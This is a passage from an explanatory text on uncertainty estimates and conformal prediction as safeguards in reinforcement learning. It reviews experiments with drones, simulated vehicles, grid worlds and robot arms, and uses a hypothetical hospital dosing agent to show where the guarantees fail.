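The interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out records and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it stays within the threshold at least 90% of the time. The argument works for any model and any kind of noise. A bad model makes the interval wider but doesn't lower this probability below 1 − α.

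The guarantee requires the records and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It also holds only on average over new cases. If the intervals are wrong for everyone with a rare condition and right for everyone else, the guarantee still holds as long as the condition affects no more than 10% of patients.

The procedure can even supply a value for λ. The designer divides each held-out error by the model's estimated uncertainty before sorting and calls the resulting threshold q. The lower end of the interval is then

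estimated value − q · u(s, a),

which is the usual penalty with q in place of λ. Suppose the hospital has 99 held-out records of dose A, each with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the 90th smallest error is 0.8. Then q is 1.6. The lower limit is 4.2 for A and 10.4 for B, so the agent gives the fatal dose. The theorem is still correct, but it says nothing about B, because a patient who gets B is not exchangeable with patients who got A.

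### Weighting the records

The threshold can be corrected when a policy only changes how often familiar situations come up. Let w(x) be the probability of a case x under the new conditions divided by its probability in the data. Tibshirani and colleagues' method weights each held-out error by the w of its case and counts the new case as an infinitely large error with weight w(x). The threshold is the smallest value for which the errors at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

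The researchers tested weighted conformal intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes on average when the test data resembled the held-out data, but 82.2% after the researchers made some kinds of case more common. Weighting raised this to 90.8%, but the results varied more from one trial to the next because a few heavily weighted records dominated the calculation. If 10 of 100 records have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, a common rule of thumb is that the set provides about as much information as 12 equally weighted records.

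This test favored the method because the researchers created the shift themselves, and so knew the exact weights, and because they drew the shifted cases from the same pool of measurements. With a learned policy, researchers have to estimate the ratio w. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) emphasizes that the method needs the exact ratio or a good approximation, even though the ratio may involve many variables.

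The infinitely large error is a useful safeguard. If the weights of 99 held-out records add up to 99 and α is 0.1, the interval becomes infinite when w(x) exceeds 11. An infinite interval is appropriate when there is too little data about a case, and an agent that goes by the lower limit will avoid that case.

Dose B never occurs in the data, so w has no finite value for it and the theorem does not apply. Weighting only changes how much each recorded error counts, and none of the recorded errors involves B. A designer who knows that B is missing can treat its interval as infinite, but then every untried dose gets an infinite interval, including the harmless ones. If the designer instead uses an estimator of w that represents B much as it represents A, B may get a modest weight and a narrow interval.

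The method also assumes that the new conditions are fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this from "feedback covariate shift", where the new conditions depend on the data already collected. A learned policy creates this kind of shift if it trains on the records that set the threshold. Keeping those records out of training helps, but the dependence returns if the policy then trains against the threshold.

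### Telling danger from general caution

No theorem covers the actions that matter most, so the case for using uncertainty as a safeguard depends on experiments. The earlier experiments, from 2017 to 2019, used networks that are small by current standards, but they exposed problems that newer methods still have to solve.

An uncertainty penalty might prevent accidents just by making a robot slow. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tested this possibility with robots that learned from their own crashes. An ensemble with dropout predicted the probability of a collision from camera images. The robot then used a more cautious estimate,

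L(m + λ · s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' outputs and L converts the result into a probability. With m = −4, s = 3 and λ = 1, the estimated probability rises from 1.8% to 27%. The cost of a collision grew with the square of the speed, so the robot slowed down when the networks disagreed.

In simulation, a drone that used this estimate crashed at lower speeds while it learned. Kahn and colleagues then replaced s with a constant, which made the drone equally cautious everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make it safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at flying at the intended speed. The disagreement among the networks was therefore informative about where the drone needed to be cautious.

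The results on physical robots were more modest. With the penalty, a drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach its target speed and its final performance was worse. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second and drove about as well as without the penalty, but each version was trained only twice. The researchers tested both robots where they had practiced, so situations were unfamiliar only early in training. The robots could also withstand slow crashes and learn from them.

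### Familiar inputs and unfamiliar behavior

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, moved the tests further from the training conditions. In their simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle that represented a pedestrian. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted the probability of collision for each of 11 headings. The vehicle chose the heading with the lowest weighted sum of collision probability, variance and travel time.

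The researchers trained the vehicle with accurate sensors and then disturbed them. The variance, summed over the headings, averaged 0.36 under training conditions. It rose to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing, and 2.41 with the pedestrian's position hidden. The vehicle had fewer collisions than the same system without the variance term in every case except missing observations, where the two did about equally well.

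The researchers also introduced pedestrians who, unlike those in training, did not cooperate in avoiding a collision. The uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the new pedestrians' movement was not unusual compared with the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are far away.

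If the second explanation is right, a better estimator would not have helped. Faulty sensors change what the vehicle observes, but an uncooperative pedestrian looks like any other until it is time to step aside, so no score computed from observations before then can tell uncooperative pedestrians from cooperative ones. Weighted conformal prediction also fails here, because it assumes that the same situation leads to the same range of outcomes in the data and in use.

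### Warnings that come too late

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied how agents handle a familiar danger in new places. In a small grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Even agents trained on 1,000 maps sometimes walked into the lava on new maps of the same kind. Averaging the Q-values of nine networks made this less common.

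So did a blocker, a separate network trained on the agent's past steps to predict which ones end in lava. If the blocker rejected an action, the agent tried its next best one. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than those without it, probably because of false alarms. Unlike an uncertainty estimate, the blocker learned from real catastrophes, and the hospital has no records of those for dose B.

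Neither averaging nor majority voting among five agents significantly reduced catastrophes in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed from those in the grid world because of the delay between a dangerous action and the catastrophe. The delay is one step in the grid world, but in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after jumping and can't change course in the air.

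They then tested whether the five agents' value estimates could at least be used to decide when to call a human. With only 10 training levels, adding the standard deviation of these estimates to their mean improved the prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predicting a catastrophe within ten steps, or when there were more training levels. The uncertainty was therefore most informative when the agent was already falling, which was too late for a human to save it.

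### Blocking before the point of no return

To be useful, a filter has to act while a safe option remains. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, designed one for robots with cameras. Their method, UNISafe, uses a dynamics model that works on a compressed representation of the images, and an ensemble whose disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. It computes a safety value for each state z:

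V(z) = the smaller of m(z) and the best V that any action can reach next.

The margin m(z) is negative if z is a known kind of failure or if the step that led there was more uncertain than a threshold. A negative V therefore means that every course of action ends in a failure or in unfamiliar territory. A fallback policy trained to keep V high takes over when the robot's ordinary policy or a human operator proposes an action that would bring V close to zero. Because V is based on a minimum rather than a sum of rewards, the robot cannot make up for a dangerous step with large gains elsewhere.

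Conformal prediction sets the threshold. For each held-out run of the robot, the method finds the uncertainty level that all but a small share of the steps stay below. It sorts these levels and picks one near the top, the 28th-lowest of 30 in one experiment. In that experiment, a new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance that no more than a tenth of its steps exceed the threshold. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar behavior, not missed dangers.

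The researchers measured both kinds of mistake with a simulated car. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the forbidden area, so every failure was new to the model. The filter wrongly approved about 5% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected about 7% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter approved more than half of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter rejected 15% of the safe states. MOPO's formula, the largest predicted noise, wrongly approved 12% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected 22% of safe ones.

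In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test compared a policy that had learned in the simulator with one that had learned offline with an uncertainty penalty subtracted from its rewards. A harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table shows how often each policy failed, and how often it ran out of time without failing or succeeding.

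| Policy and filter | Failed | Timed out | Failed, harder task | Timed out, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in simulator, no filter | 41% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Learned in simulator, filter without uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| Learned in simulator, UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 22% | 14% |
| Learned offline with penalty, no filter | 63% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Learned offline with penalty, UNISafe | 26% | 33% | 36% | 23% |

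The filter without uncertainty accounted for the failures in the data but treated the model as reliable everywhere, and it barely helped on the harder task. UNISafe roughly halved the failure rate of the policy from the simulator, to 20%, which is still far from safe. With a cruder measure of uncertainty, the variance of the ensemble's average predictions, the robot failed slightly less often on the standard task (18%) but timed out in 28% of trials.

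Seo and colleagues conclude from the offline policy's results that a penalty on the reward is not enough for safety. They may be right, but they report only one value, λ = 0.5, and the experiments on ANYmal D show that the choice of λ matters a lot. Removing the penalty left a policy that did nothing meaningful, so the penalty had helped somewhat.

### Tests on physical robots

The researchers used UNISafe to keep a real robot arm from toppling a tower of Jenga blocks. The model had learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. For the test, they replayed 50 sequences of movements that make the tower collapse and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the trials with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that did not use uncertainty.

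This is the clearest evidence that an uncertainty estimate can prevent physical accidents, but the conditions were favorable. The blocks were arranged almost the same way in every trial, and Seo and colleagues say that the filter would not work reliably on a different tower. The replayed movements were also not adapted to the filter, whereas training a policy against it would have searched for whatever the filter missed.

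Uncertainty estimates help more when the data contain fewer failures. In another version of the car task, the researchers added random drives to 1,000 expert ones. With no random drives, and so no examples of failure, the filter that ignored uncertainty judged states no better than chance, while UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%. An uncertainty estimate is therefore most valuable when designers have no examples of failure, but without those examples they can't check the estimate.

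Li, Krause and Hutter tested a penalty without a filter on the physical ANYmal D robot. They collected about an hour of walking, or 180,000 time steps, trained a policy inside the learned model, and ran it successfully on the robot. They attribute part of the success to the data, which came from an expert policy that never fell or hit anything. The penalty kept the new policy close to that behavior. But training on the real data alone was not fully stable, partly because the recordings didn't show when the feet and knees touched something. They recommend adding data from a simulator.

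This robot did roughly what the recorded one had done, so the test shows that a penalty can keep a policy in familiar states. It doesn't show what happens when outside events push the robot into unfamiliar ones. The penalty applies only during training, and the method has no check to stop the trained policy in an unfamiliar state.

### What the agent does instead

Blocking an action is only as safe as whatever replaces it. A drone can slow down, and a game can end without harm. But Lütjens and colleagues point out that slowing or stopping is not always safe, for instance on a highway or near someone who means harm. Their vehicle steers toward headings with less uncertainty, which works only if such a heading exists.

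A learned fallback can also fail, since it comes from the same data and model as the rest of the system. Seo and colleagues therefore check the fallback too, and if its action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. In the Jenga setup, the robot kept working when the target block had a different color and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a sensible last resort in that setting, but less so when a robot arm is holding something over a person.

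False alarms determine how often the agent needs its fallback. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and a filter has the same error rates as the one in the simulated car, missing 5% of dangerous actions and rejecting 7% of safe ones. It will raise about 74 false alarms for every danger it catches. If the hospital's fallback is a doctor who needs ten minutes to review each case, catching one fatal dose takes about twelve hours of the doctor's time, which many hospitals would accept. But if the fallback is to withhold treatment, then for each patient the filter saves, about 74 others go without a dose that would have helped them.
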